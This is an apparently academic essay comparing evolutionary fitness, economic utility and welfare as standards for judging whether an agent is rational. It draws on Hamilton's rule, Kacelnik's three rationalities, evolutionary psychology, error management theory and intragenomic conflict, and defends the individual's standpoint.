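# Rational for the Genes or for the Individual: Evolutionary Fitness, Welfare and the Judging of Agents

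## Fitness, utility and welfare: the ideas the dispute depends on

Biologists, economists and philosophers all describe behaviour as "rational", but they mean different things by it. Some biologists call an act rational when it does the most to spread the agent's genes. Economists usually ask whether a person's choices are consistent, and philosophers ask whether the person has good reasons. In ordinary talk the word often means something nearer to prudence, acting so that your own life goes well. These standards usually agree; starving to death, for example, is bad by all of them. The dispute is about cases where an act is rational by one standard but not by another.

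Contraception is the clearest such case. Suppose a woman of fifty never wanted children, used contraception for as long as she needed to, and is glad of how things turned out. She has done about as badly as an organism can in terms of descendants, but well by her own goals and by most accounts of a good life. Someone who calls her choice irrational and someone who calls it sensible may agree on every fact about her but judge the choice by different standards. Each standard has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with the others.

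### Genes and the bodies that carry them

Natural selection requires only that organisms differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of those affect how many descendants an organism leaves. Variants that raise that number become more common. Fitness is the expected success of an organism, or of a type of organism, in leaving descendants, relative to others in its population. The definition uses expected success to exclude luck. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was not the fitter twin. Fitness is relative because three offspring is a good result where the average is two and a poor one where the average is five. A trait that exists because it raised the fitness of the ancestors who had it is an adaptation.

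Genes can outlast the organisms that carry them through this process. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins introduced the terms "replicator" for the thing that is copied, in our case the gene, and "vehicle" for the body that carries it. Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), which builds on this distinction, explains that vehicles deal with the environment, and how well they do determines how many copies of their replicators get made. For a replicator, success means only becoming more common relative to its competitors.

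Each child gets a random half of a parent's genes, so having children doesn't copy the parent. By the fifth generation, the expected overlap is one thirty-second. Dawkins gives the example of Elizabeth II, who was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes.

The philosopher David Hull and others prefer "interactor" to "vehicle" because "vehicle" makes the organism sound passive. Stanovich agrees that "interactor" is more accurate but keeps "vehicle" because he wants readers to be disturbed enough to start pursuing goals of their own. Saying that genes "want" something is also shorthand. When biologists say that an act serves a gene's interests, they mean that acts of that kind tend to leave more copies of the gene. The dispute is about whether such a fact could ever make an act rational, and readers shouldn't take the metaphor as an answer.

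### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A worker honey bee spends her life gathering food for her mother's larvae and has no offspring. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), classes such behaviour as altruistic in the biological sense, meaning that it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another organism's. The label doesn't imply that the actor is moral or intends to help. Such behaviour looks like a problem for the theory of natural selection, because if helpers leave fewer offspring than their rivals, selection ought to remove the tendency to help.

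It need not, because relatives share genes. W. D. Hamilton turned this thought into algebra in 1964. His rule, as Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, state it, is that natural selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if and only if

*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the actor, both measured in reproductive fitness, and *r* is the relatedness between the two. For full siblings in a species like ours, *r* is 0.5. Suppose a helper gives up one offspring and this lets a full sibling raise three extra. The sum is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so selection favours the help. For a half-sibling, *r* is 0.25 and the sum is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so selection works against the same act.

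You can see why we multiply by *r* by counting copies of a gene. Say the helper carries one copy of a rare gene. Each child of her own would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. Her sibling has a one-in-two chance of carrying it, so each of the sibling's children has a one-in-four chance. She forgoes 1 × ½ = 0.5 expected copies and gains 3 × ¼ = 0.75. Her net gain of 0.25 copies is worth half a child of her own, the same +0.5 as before. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. He would break exactly even in either case, since 2 × ½ and 8 × ⅛ both equal 1.

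Inclusive fitness is the corresponding score for a whole organism. Hamilton calculates it by taking the organism's own offspring, subtracting those due to the behaviour of others, and adding the organism's effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness (*r*). In Rubin's example, an organism has three expected offspring, one of them due to a neighbour's help, and causes that neighbour to have one extra offspring. Its personal fitness is 3, and its inclusive fitness is 2 + *r*, or 2.5 if the two are full siblings.

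Only offspring that the organism *causes* count. A childless uncle gets no credit for nephews who would have existed without him. Contraception does not in itself count against someone under the fitness standard. If the woman had forgone one child and her freedom from childcare had enabled her sister to raise three more, her score would be +0.5, the same as the helper's. A couple who space their births so that more of their children survive may also score higher. The woman does badly by this standard only because nothing like this happened in her case.

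There is a long quarrel about how much of this is correct. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". A rebuttal followed with 137 signatures, and in a separate reply Andy Gardner and colleagues insisted that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions. Birch and Okasha argue, persuasively, that both sides were right about different rules:

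- In the *special* version, *b* and *c* are fixed payoffs in a particular model. This version fails as soon as payoffs stop adding up neatly, for instance when help is worth more to a recipient who is also a helper.
- In the *general* version, *b* and *c* are regression coefficients, statistical averages over the whole population that relate an organism's fitness to its own genes and to those of its social partners. This version is always true, however complicated the payoffs.
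- The *approximate* version is the one that most kin selection theorists use. It tolerates payoffs that don't add up, but it requires that selection be weak and that the effects of genes add together.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares the general version of the rule, which is always true, to the statement that a candidate wins the US presidency if and only if that candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes. The statement is correct and breaks the result down usefully, but it can't be used to forecast the result. Birch still defends the general version as a way of sorting explanations. If a trait reduces its bearer's number of offspring and spreads anyway, either relatives are benefiting or something other than selection between organisms is responsible.

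In the general version, the benefit *b* can also be positive when nobody has helped anybody. Benjamin Allen and colleagues imagined a "hanger-on" trait whose bearers seek out very fit individuals but do nothing to help them. Those individuals have many offspring, so *b* comes out positive.

The hanger-on case matters to anyone who wants to judge acts by inclusive fitness, because a verdict on an agent needs a score that the agent's own behaviour produces. Hamilton's causal score is of this kind. Birch thinks its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in any real population, but argues that they hold approximately under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton thought built complex adaptations. So the standard is usable, though approximate. Paternotte (2020) notes that nobody has formally established the further claim that selection makes organisms act as if they were maximising this score.

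### Utility

Economists have a maximising story too, but the quantity in it is of another kind. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Give tea the number 3, coffee 2 and water 1, and the person always picks the available drink with the highest number. Those numbers are utilities. 100, 7 and 0 would do just as well, since here only the order matters. (When choices involve risk, the theory adds further conditions and the gaps between the numbers start to matter as well.)

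If the same person also prefers water to tea, the scheme fails. Tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than water, and water a higher number than tea, which is impossible. Numbers can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are consistent. More generally, as Bhui, Dorst and colleagues explain in *The roots of rationality*, if choices satisfy the standard axioms, one can represent them as maximising a stable preference ordering, whatever process produced them.

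Utility in this sense is a number that represents preferences, and it need not measure pleasure, welfare or fitness. A hermit who consistently prefers hunger to company maximises utility by going hungry rather than seeking company. Biologists can say what an animal would have to maximise to count as fit before they observe it. Economists have to find out what a person prefers, and they do not criticise those preferences as long as they are consistent.

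### Welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is non-instrumentally good *for* a person. "For" is the most important word in this definition, because a donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, without necessarily being good for the donor. "Non-instrumentally" rules out things like wealth, which, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out, are valuable only as a means to something else.

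Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with this: if an oyster feels some faint pleasure and lives long enough, its life must eventually become better than eighty years of a rich human life. Some hedonists accept this result, but many people can't. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you any pleasant experiences you like for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank. People who would refuse to plug in seem to care about something besides how life feels.

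Desire theories, the second family, make welfare depend on getting what you want. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's version, in which the best life for someone is the one that would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On standard forms of the view, the desired thing only has to happen, and you need not feel satisfied or even know about it. A familiar objection is that people often get what they wanted and find that they are no better off.

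The third family consists of objective list theories, on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The lists usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement. They could also include raising children, but that wouldn't bring welfare very close to fitness. An adoptive parent would have this good in full without gaining any genetic descendants by adopting, while an anonymous sperm donor would have none of it, however many descendants resulted.

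Most philosophers who write on the subject think one account of welfare should cover every creature whose life can go well or badly, including animals. This further separates welfare from fitness. If a worker bee feels nothing, a hedonist has to say that she has no welfare, even though her inclusive fitness is as well defined as any other organism's.

### One choice, three verdicts

Fitness, utility and welfare can each favor a different option only when there are at least three options. Consider a thirty-year-old linguist who has three. She can have four children, starting now. She can spend twenty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language, poor and mostly alone. Or she can teach at a school near her friends and have one child. She wants to write the dictionary more than anything else, and she knows it will make her miserable.

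| Life | Children | Her own ranking | Pleasure over pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large family | 4 | third | middling |
| Dictionary | 0 | first | lowest |
| School | 1 | second | highest |

Leaving aside any effect on her relatives, the large family ranks highest by fitness, the dictionary by her preferences, and the school by welfare as a hedonist understands it. She has made no mistake in reasoning, and better information wouldn't make the same option rank highest on all three.

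The third verdict depends on the theory of welfare. A desire theorist may well say that the dictionary life is also the best one *for her*, which leaves only two verdicts. Even that isn't certain, because Parfit's formula counts the desires of a whole life, and at sixty she may wish she had had the child. Objective list theorists would favour the dictionary if they prize achievement and the school if they prize friendship. People who say that evolution and the individual's good conflict often rely on one of these theories without naming it, and the size of the conflict varies with the theory.

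### Three meanings of "rational"

Researchers haven't agreed on what "rational" means. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, calls rationality one of the most central concepts in cognitive science and one of the least well defined. Another entry in the same reference work, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a range of normative standards, each with its own waves of experiments. Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, traces the disagreement through economics, psychology, public policy and philosophy.

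In his lecture *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology*, the Oxford biologist Alex Kacelnik (2004) separated three meanings of rationality, and people still use his distinction.

*PP-rationality* is the sense that philosophers and psychologists use. An agent is rational in this sense when it holds its beliefs for appropriate reasons rather than out of emotion, faith or arbitrary choice, so its rationality depends on the process behind its beliefs. Bateson (2010) observes in *Rational Choice Behavior* that this is close to the dictionary meaning. Kacelnik objects that PP-rationality concerns mental entities, which a scientist who studies crows can't observe directly.

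*E-rationality* is the economist's sense, consistent choice or the maximising of utility, and it is silent about how the agent arrived at the choice.

*B-rationality* is the biologist's concept of rationality. In the lecture, Kacelnik defined it as an individual maximising the future frequency of its own genes. When effects on relatives are counted, this amounts to maximising inclusive fitness. Like E-rationality, it concerns behaviour, but it specifies in advance what the behaviour has to achieve.

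A nursing mother's losses count differently under the three kinds of rationality. Producing milk uses up a mammal's body reserves and can delay her next pregnancy. B-rationality depends on whether the gain in offspring outweighs the loss. If nursing longer reduces her future offspring by 0.3 on average and raises the present one's chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.9, she gains 0.2 offspring overall, so B-rationality requires her to continue, however thin she gets. Her thinness doesn't count against her under E-rationality either. E-rationality requires only that her choices about feeding and weaning fit a single ordering, so a mother who consistently weaned early would also be E-rational. PP-rationality depends on her reasons. A woman may have good or bad grounds for her beliefs about milk, but a seal probably has none, and is better described as "arational", the term Bhui and colleagues list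 for cases where the criteria don't apply.

None of the three answers covers whether the mother is worse off. Kacelnik's scheme has no separate category for welfare. E-rationality includes it only if you assume that people prefer what is good for them, an assumption economists do slip into. Kacelnik's own slides, for example, present E-rationality as the pursuit of one's own interests and then test it with a game played for real money. The first player can stop and take £1.00, leaving the partner 50p, or can trust the partner with the next move. A trusted partner can stop and take £1.25, leaving the first player 80p, or can return the trust, which makes £1.20 each possible. If both players care only about money, the partner will take the £1.25, so the first player should stop and take the £1.00. Yet over half of the participants trusted a stranger whose photograph had a neutral expression,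 and close to 70% trusted a smiling one.

Kacelnik reads this as a violation of E-rationality. The choice certainly violates selfishness about money, but it is not obviously inconsistent, because someone who would rather trust than take an extra 20p may have orderly preferences.

Kacelnik is more careful about B-rationality, the notion he favours. He told the same audience that evolutionary theory predicts it only for average *past* circumstances, not for every present problem. Selection builds mechanisms that did well on the whole in the conditions that shaped them, so we should not expect any creature to maximise its fitness in all circumstances. His example is brood parasitism. A small bird feeds whatever gapes in its nest, which is nearly always its own young but occasionally a cuckoo. Contraception fits the same pattern, since a liking for sex was enough to produce children before contraception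 existed. Biologists call this a mismatch, meaning that a trait stops doing what it used to do because the present environment differs from the one in which it evolved. By contrast, in the note that Bateson quotes, Darwin describes rational actions as the ones an animal needs for circumstances that are *rare* in the history of its species. Those are the circumstances in which Kacelnik warns us not to expect fitness-maximising.

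Kacelnik calls local failures of B-rationality common and unproblematic for evolutionary theory. That seems right as a remark about explanation, since a biologist can explain why the duped bird acts as it does. But it doesn't settle whether the bird, or the woman who is glad she never had children, has done anything *irrational*. We still need to know which standard should define irrationality when different actions would best serve an agent's inclusive fitness, its own goals and its welfare. We also need to know whether the answer carries over to an agent with a designer, who, unlike natural selection, has a purpose in mind.

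## The case for judging rationality by evolved function

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby think biology can tell us which standard of rationality to use. As evolutionary psychologists, they study the mind as a set of mechanisms that natural selection built to solve particular problems. In *Better than Rational* (1994), they recall a seminar at which a prominent economist announced that "behavior is either rational or it's psychological". On that view, only mistakes need a psychological explanation. Cosmides and Tooby reply that rational behaviour needs one too, because the natural state of a universe full of rocks is no behaviour at all. Everything an animal does, sensible or foolish, comes from machinery in its nervous system that selection built.

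This is a claim about explanation, and plenty of people could accept it without changing their minds about what is rational. In later work Cosmides and Tooby went further and argued that evolutionary biology also supplies the standard for judging how well people reason. Their argument comes to this:

1. A choice or a way of reasoning is rational only relative to some goal.
2. Scientists, mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice for recent goals, such as producing scientific knowledge and understanding markets.
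3. Those goals had no part in shaping the human mind. Selection shaped it to solve problems that our hunter-gatherer ancestors met again and again, and whose solution helped them to reproduce.
4. So those ancestral problems supply the standard. A mechanism that produces inferences or choices is rational when its features suit the problem for which selection built it.

If this is right, many of the errors in psychology textbooks aren't errors, because the psychologists tested people against the wrong standard.

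### How well the premises hold up

The claim that rationality is relative to a goal is mostly right. Eating charcoal is a foolish way to satisfy hunger, but sensible if you have just swallowed poison. You might object that someone who believes against all the evidence that she will win the lottery is irrational whatever her goals are. Cosmides and Tooby could answer that having true beliefs is a goal too, and I doubt that this objection matters much to the argument. But the claim doesn't specify whose goal counts, and in the charcoal example the goal is the eater's.

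The premise about logic and probability is weaker, because people can invent a tool for one purpose and find that it works for others. Suppose a hunter knows that if the antelope had come this way, there would be fresh tracks, and he sees none. If he still concludes that it came this way, he goes hungry because his inference is invalid. Hunters had reason to make the valid inference, that the antelope did not come this way, long before logicians named it *modus tollens*. Biologists also use probability theory to work out how an animal ought to forage, so the evolutionary standard already contains some of the mathematics it is supposed to replace.

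*Better than Rational* makes a stronger argument against general-purpose methods. A specialised mechanism can rely on assumptions about the problem it solves, which a method that has to work on every problem can't do. For example, incest often produced children with birth defects throughout human evolution. A person who had to learn this by observation would need a lot of data and might get it too late, whereas someone born with an aversion to sex with siblings doesn't need any. Cosmides and Tooby call such mechanisms "better than rational" because they reach good outcomes that general methods reach slowly or never.

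That may well be true, but it compares two procedures. The aversion beats the general method because it gets the right result with less effort, so we still need a standard for the right result. A sailor who steers by a rule of thumb may do better than one who attempts the full calculation, and we find out by checking where each ends up.

Some of the best-known evidence for the claim about the mind's origins comes from a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether somebody has broken a rule. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet describe a version in which a chief called Big Kiku owes cassava root to men who get a facial tattoo. When asked whether he had cheated any of four men, 74% of people chose the right cards. Only 28% did when asked whether he had been generous to any of them, although the cards were identical. Cosmides and Tooby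 infer that we have a specialised mechanism for catching cheats.

Other psychologists explain such results differently. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak think people acquire rules about permission and obligation during their own lives, through general learning methods. Denise Cummins proposes an inborn mechanism for reasoning about all kinds of permissions, promises and threats, which she traces to life in dominance hierarchies. Samuels and colleagues take no position on which explanation is correct.

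On any of these accounts, selection would have built the human mind, so the third premise survives in some form. But the fourth premise also depends on how specialised the mind's mechanisms are, because the evolutionary standard is less definite for more general mechanisms. If selection gave us a very general ability to learn, there is no single ancestral problem to judge it against, and calling it "well suited to its problem" tells us very little.

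We can judge even a highly specialised mechanism differently depending on which inputs we count. The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes a mechanism's *proper domain*, the information it evolved to process, from its *actual domain*, everything in the present environment that triggers it. Ground squirrels give an alarm call when a hawk flies over, and they give the same call when a zoologist flies a drone shaped like a hawk. In a park full of such drones, the alarm does very well if we count only hawks, but much worse if we count everything that triggers it.

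Samuels and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to choose between these domains. We have to pick some range of tasks, since it makes no sense to criticise a toaster for being a bad typewriter, but they think different purposes call for different ranges. That seems right to me. We should look at hawks to learn why squirrels have the alarm, and at the drones to learn whether this squirrel is wasting its afternoon. Cosmides and Tooby choose the ancestral range, which suits their interest in how the mind works, but their premises don't show that everyone else has to choose it too.

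### From the mechanism's function to the person's goal

The biggest gap in the argument is that "goal" changes meaning between the first premise and the last. In the first, a goal is something a person is trying to bring about, like satisfying hunger. In the last, it is the function of a mechanism, meaning the effect that explains why selection kept that mechanism. My heart's function is to pump blood, and it had this function long before I had any goals concerning blood. Similarly, people who use contraception pursue sex without aiming to reproduce, although reproduction is its evolved function.

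Like Kacelnik, evolutionary psychologists tie our traits to reproductive success in the *past*. Cosmides and Tooby, like almost everyone in the field, don't claim that people try to have as many descendants as possible. The economist David Friedman points out in *Economics and Evolutionary Psychology* that if people did try, the population of rich countries would be growing much faster than it is. But then the first premise requires us to judge a person by the goals that her evolved traits have given her, which may have very little to do with descendants.

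Cosmides and Tooby's best reply is that they are judging mechanisms rather than people. Taken literally, their conclusion is about whether a mechanism is well made, and the obvious standard for that is its function. We call a knife good because it cuts, even if its owner only uses it to open letters. This reply has some force against their original opponents, because a psychologist who says the human mind is badly designed is making a claim about design, and it is fair to ask what the design was for.

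Defenders of the evolutionary standard could add that selection helped shape people's goals. Cosmides and Tooby argue that it could not plausibly have produced a mind that simply picks up whatever preferences are around it. So anyone who appeals to "the agent's own goals" is appealing to something that selection helped to make. I think this is true but doesn't help the defenders' case, because a goal can come from selection without being a goal *of* having descendants. Hunger, for example, evolved because animals that ate left more offspring, but a hungry person's goal is to eat.

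So the reply saves the argument by narrowing its conclusion. We can still conclude that a mechanism is well made for the conditions that shaped it, but the argument no longer bears on whether the woman who is glad she never had children chose badly.

### Error management: the snake and the stick

Evolutionary psychologists also have a more specific account of why apparent errors can be useful. In *Adaptive Rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) examine the many biases that social psychologists have reported from an evolutionary standpoint. Their main idea, *error management theory*, is that when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than another, selection should favour mechanisms that often make the less harmful mistake in order to avoid the more harmful one.

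Suppose you are walking through long grass and see something thin and curved. On 5% of such occasions it is a snake, and otherwise it is a stick. If you ignore a snake, the cost is 100. If you jump away from a stick, the cost is 1, for the wasted energy. If you jump away from a real snake, or ignore a stick, you lose nothing. (I have made these numbers up, and only their ratios matter.)

Someone who always jumps wastes energy 95% of the time, for an average loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, while someone who never jumps gets bitten 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. Always jumping is usually the wrong response, but its average loss is less than a fifth of that from never jumping.

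So far the harms have been measured in fitness, but they can also be measured in the walker's own distress. Suppose a bite still counts as 100, but each false alarm leaves her shaking for an hour, which she rates at 10. The expected harm from always jumping is now 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while the expected harm from never jumping is still 5, so never jumping is now the better policy.

| What counts as a cost | Chance of a snake | Always jump | Never jump | Better policy |
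|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fitness | 5% | 0.95 | 5 | jump |
| Her own distress | 5% | 9.5 | 5 | don't jump |
| Lost fitness, few snakes | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.1 | don't jump |

In general, if *p* is the chance of a snake, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of a false alarm, it pays to jump when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, with fitness costs and 10/110, or about 9%, with distress costs. A 5% chance of a snake falls between the two, so the verdict depends on whose costs we use. The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, a mismatch, in which the costs are still in fitness but snakes have become rare. In the row above it, the environment hasn't changed.

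In *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick use error management theory against the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, arguing that human minds evolved to make inferences that were "adaptive, not normatively logical". I think this contrast is misleading, because the calculation above is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, which textbooks on decisions recommend. A walker who correctly believes there is a 5% chance of a snake, and jumps to be safe, has made no error in logic or probability. If her brain instead made her *believe* there was a snake, that belief would usually be false, but we can't tell from her jump alone which happened.

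Cosmides and Tooby explain generosity to strangers with the same arithmetic. As in Kacelnik's trust game, people in experiments are often kinder to anonymous partners than selfish players would be. With two colleagues, they simulated the evolution of agents that formed accurate beliefs about the chance of meeting a partner again. Selection then determined how readily the agents cooperated given those beliefs. Agents evolved to cooperate 70 to 90% of the time even when they believed a single meeting was more likely, because missing out on a long partnership is a far bigger loss than one wasted gift. Suppose a wasted gift loses the agent 1 point, a lasting partnership gains it 20, and the chance of a partnership is 10%. Cooperating then gains 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points on average.

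Cosmides and Tooby conclude that this generosity is not an irrational bias. This is true by construction in the simulation, which defines payoffs as numbers of offspring. But a person in a laboratory has other payoffs. Whether giving is a mistake for her depends on what she wants, as it does for Kacelnik's players, no matter how well the disposition served her ancestors.

### Rational analysis and ecological rationality

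Two other approaches in psychology use similar language, and people often run them together with the evolutionary argument. Neither needs fitness as its goal.

John Anderson's *rational analysis*, which he set out around 1990, is a method for building theories. The researcher specifies the goal of a mental system and the environment in which it works, makes as few assumptions as possible about its limits, then calculates the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. For memory, the goal might be to retrieve useful facts without too much searching. Forgetting then looks less like a defect, since a fact that nobody has needed for ten years is probably not worth a search today. Anderson hoped that evolution would explain why minds come close to the optimum, but the researcher chooses the goal, and people can have the goal of finding useful facts with little searching whether or not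 they have children.

Gerd Gigerenzer's *ecological rationality* is about the fit between a rule of thumb and the environment in which someone uses it. Suppose you have to guess which of two cities is larger. You could use only the most reliable clue, such as whether one of them is a capital, or you could count how many clues favour each city. Bhui and colleagues explain that the first method works well where one clue is much better than the rest, and the second where the clues are about equally good. They connect this to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method is best in every environment, because any assumption that helps in one will mislead in another.

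The goal in the city game is to name the larger city, and a correct answer has no effect on anyone's descendants. Gigerenzer's idea also applies to present environments. Cosmides and Tooby use his work, including experiments in which people reason better about frequencies than about single probabilities, as evidence of what our ancestors' minds had to handle. But you can accept everything Gigerenzer says about rules of thumb and still judge people by their own goals. A doctor who picks a good rule for deciding which patients to admit is ecologically rational whether or not our ancestors had anything like a hospital.

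### Whether the genes have a single standpoint

The argument so far has assumed that we know what acting for one's genes would involve. But an organism's genes often don't all gain from the same acts, although its single score for inclusive fitness suggests that they do.

The philosopher Samir Okasha examined the assumption in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He thinks biologists may treat an organism as an agent only if it has what he calls *unity of purpose*. Its traits must have evolved "because of their contributions to a single overall goal", namely the organism's fitness (quoted in Robert Wilson's review of the book). If the traits serve different ends, it's no use asking what the organism is trying to do.

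Flowering plants are a good example of disunity. Most of a plant's genes are in the cell nucleus, and the plant passes them on through both seeds and pollen. A few are in the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy, and most species pass those genes on only through seeds. In these species, a mitochondrial gene in a pollen grain doesn't reach the next generation. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen at all.

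A hypothetical example shows why such a gene can spread. Suppose a normal plant makes 10 seeds and fathers another 10 through its pollen. A male-sterile plant fathers none, but uses the spare resources to make 12 seeds.

| | Normal plant | Male-sterile plant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected copies of a nuclear gene (half of all offspring) | 10 | 6 |
| Copies of a mitochondrial gene (every seed) | 10 | 12 |

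The mitochondrial gene gains a fifth, while the nuclear gene loses two-fifths. Sterility would have to more than double the number of seeds for the nuclear genes to gain too. So selection also favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production, and the two sets of genes evolve against each other.

Something similar happens in animals. In *The War Within*, Cameron describes work by Fanny Laugier and colleagues on the freshwater snail *Physa acuta*, a species in which each animal is normally both male and female. They found that this kind of male sterility declines when the snails' nuclear genes can resist it.

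Okasha says that we can regard male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, but not of the plant. Wilson isn't convinced that we have to change the subject from plants to genes. He discusses a case in the red fire ant, where some workers decapitate queens with two copies of one version of a gene called *Gp-9*. The workers have a different combination of versions and probably recognise these queens by smell. Queens with two copies of the other version die anyway. The killing helps the version that the victims lack. Dawkins called this kind of effect a *green beard* effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them treat others with green beards differently.

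A biologist could describe the *Gp-9* version as an agent that eliminates its competitor. But Wilson points out that the whole ant smells the queen and attacks her, so we could treat the ant as the agent instead. He also raises a dilemma for the view that agents need unity of purpose. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason destroys that unity, hardly any organism has it, because genes that cheat are common. If unity comes in degrees, we can still treat the plant as an agent despite a few cheating genes, just as we call people agents despite their conflicting desires. We could say that the plant "tolerates" its mitochondria.

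Jonathan Birch, also reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, supports Wilson with a different argument. Birch argues that an organism that behaves flexibly faces something like a choice, whereas nothing a gene does at the molecular level resembles one. Some gene variants spread through a population and others disappear, and talk of a gene's choices recasts this process as a story about one chooser. Birch finds such talk useful but calls it "more richly fictional" than talk about an organism's choices.

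I think Wilson and Birch are right about description, but their point doesn't make evolutionary rationality a workable standard, because a standard has to rank the options. Making pollen would be better for the plant if we count its nuclear genes, but not if we count its mitochondrial genes. Saying that the plant "tolerates" sterility already assumes that we should count the nuclear genes.

Defenders of the organism can cite *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, which compares organisms to parliaments in which the majority generally settles conflicts over traits. Nuclear genes far outnumber mitochondrial ones, and many of them can mutate in ways that suppress a selfish gene. This explains how bodies can work as well as they do even though selfish genes and cancer cells can erode them from within. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren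 (2023) call this contrast between organisms' apparent unity of purpose and their internal conflicts the paradox of the organism. Some conflict remains, and Gardner and Ubeda (2017) note that researchers have linked conflict within the genome to human disorders ranging from autism to polycystic ovarian syndrome.

Sometimes no single strategy is best for a majority of an organism's genes. David Haig's *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) argues that we can treat organisms as optimisers when the same strategy is best for all their genes, but that this is often not the case in dealings with relatives. One reason is *genomic imprinting*, in which a gene's effect depends on which parent it came from. Okasha's *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* (2020) credits Haig with seeing that selection could then favour different strategies for the maternal and paternal copies.

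Take the half-sibling from the discussion of Hamilton's rule, where giving up one offspring so that the half-sibling could raise three came to −0.25. Suppose the two share only a mother. A gene that the helper got from her mother has a one-in-two chance of being in the half-sibling as well, and a gene she got from her father has none:

- maternal copy: 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5
- paternal copy: 0 × 3 − 1 = −1

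The figure of −0.25 is the average of these two values. The average applies to most genes, because their effects don't depend on which parent they came from, but not to imprinted genes. Each parent contributes half of the genome.

How much this affects human behaviour is unclear. *Does intragenomic conflict predict intrapersonal conflict?* (2016) reports that a high fraction of imprinted gene expression occurs in the brain. Hamilton, Robert Trivers and Haig all proposed that this may explain some of the inner conflicts people feel, but the paper calls the proposal speculation.

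Biologists also disagree about what "conflict" means here. J. Arvid Ågren and Manus Patten brought several of the positions together in a collection of essays, *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025). According to Publishers Weekly's review, one contributor takes conflict between levels of an organism to be a metaphor, and would count selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism and its interests. This would restore the organism's unity, but partly by definition. Counting a part as separate is plausible for a tumour, but much less so for the half of your genes that came from your father.

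A defender of evolutionary rationality could stipulate that the score that counts is the average over the nuclear genes. This convention is sensible for predicting how most traits evolve, but its predictive success doesn't give an animal a reason to care about the score. The defender would need such a reason to call an animal irrational for departing from the average.

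## The case for the individual's standpoint

A person doesn't need to be given a reason to care about her own goals, because having a goal already involves caring about something. This gives the individual's standpoint an advantage over the genes'. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have defended a theory of rationality that adopts the individual's standpoint. They contrast this theory with evolutionary psychology in their chapter *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals: How evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality* (2003).

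The argument for the individual's standpoint depends on distinguishing a gene's success from a person's. Selection favours whatever makes a gene more common, whereas instrumental rationality concerns the whole person and means choosing what best serves your own goals given your beliefs. In Dawkins's terms, the gene is a replicator and the person is its vehicle, and an act that benefits one may not benefit the other. When we ask whether a person is rational, we should measure the person's success. So if an act spreads her genes but defeats her goals, she has failed, even if acts of this kind worked well for her ancestors.

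Stanovich and West think evolutionary psychologists often find that a habit of mind was adaptive and then mistakenly treat the people who have it as rational. The psychologists David Over and Jonathan Evans make the same complaint. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (2001), they add that individuals' goals vary a great deal and may include avoiding reproduction.

### How a vehicle comes to have goals of its own

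Genes influence an animal's decisions by helping to build the nervous system that makes them, but they can't intervene at the moment of decision. Stanovich compares this to the problem of controlling explorer vehicles on Mars. Signals from Earth took too long to arrive for anyone to steer the vehicles around rocks, so engineers gave them some general goals and enough intelligence to work out the details. He calls this long-leash control. Short-leash control is more like flying a model aeroplane or, in a living thing, like a reflex.

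Long-leash goals have to be general. Stanovich and West point out that genes could not have built in the goal of mating with a particular woman at 6:57 p.m. on Friday 13 June. Selection instead produced a general liking for sex, which people can satisfy while using contraception. The philosopher Adam Morton similarly remarks that the ability to reason helped our ancestors to reproduce, but our enjoyment of chess does nothing for our genes.

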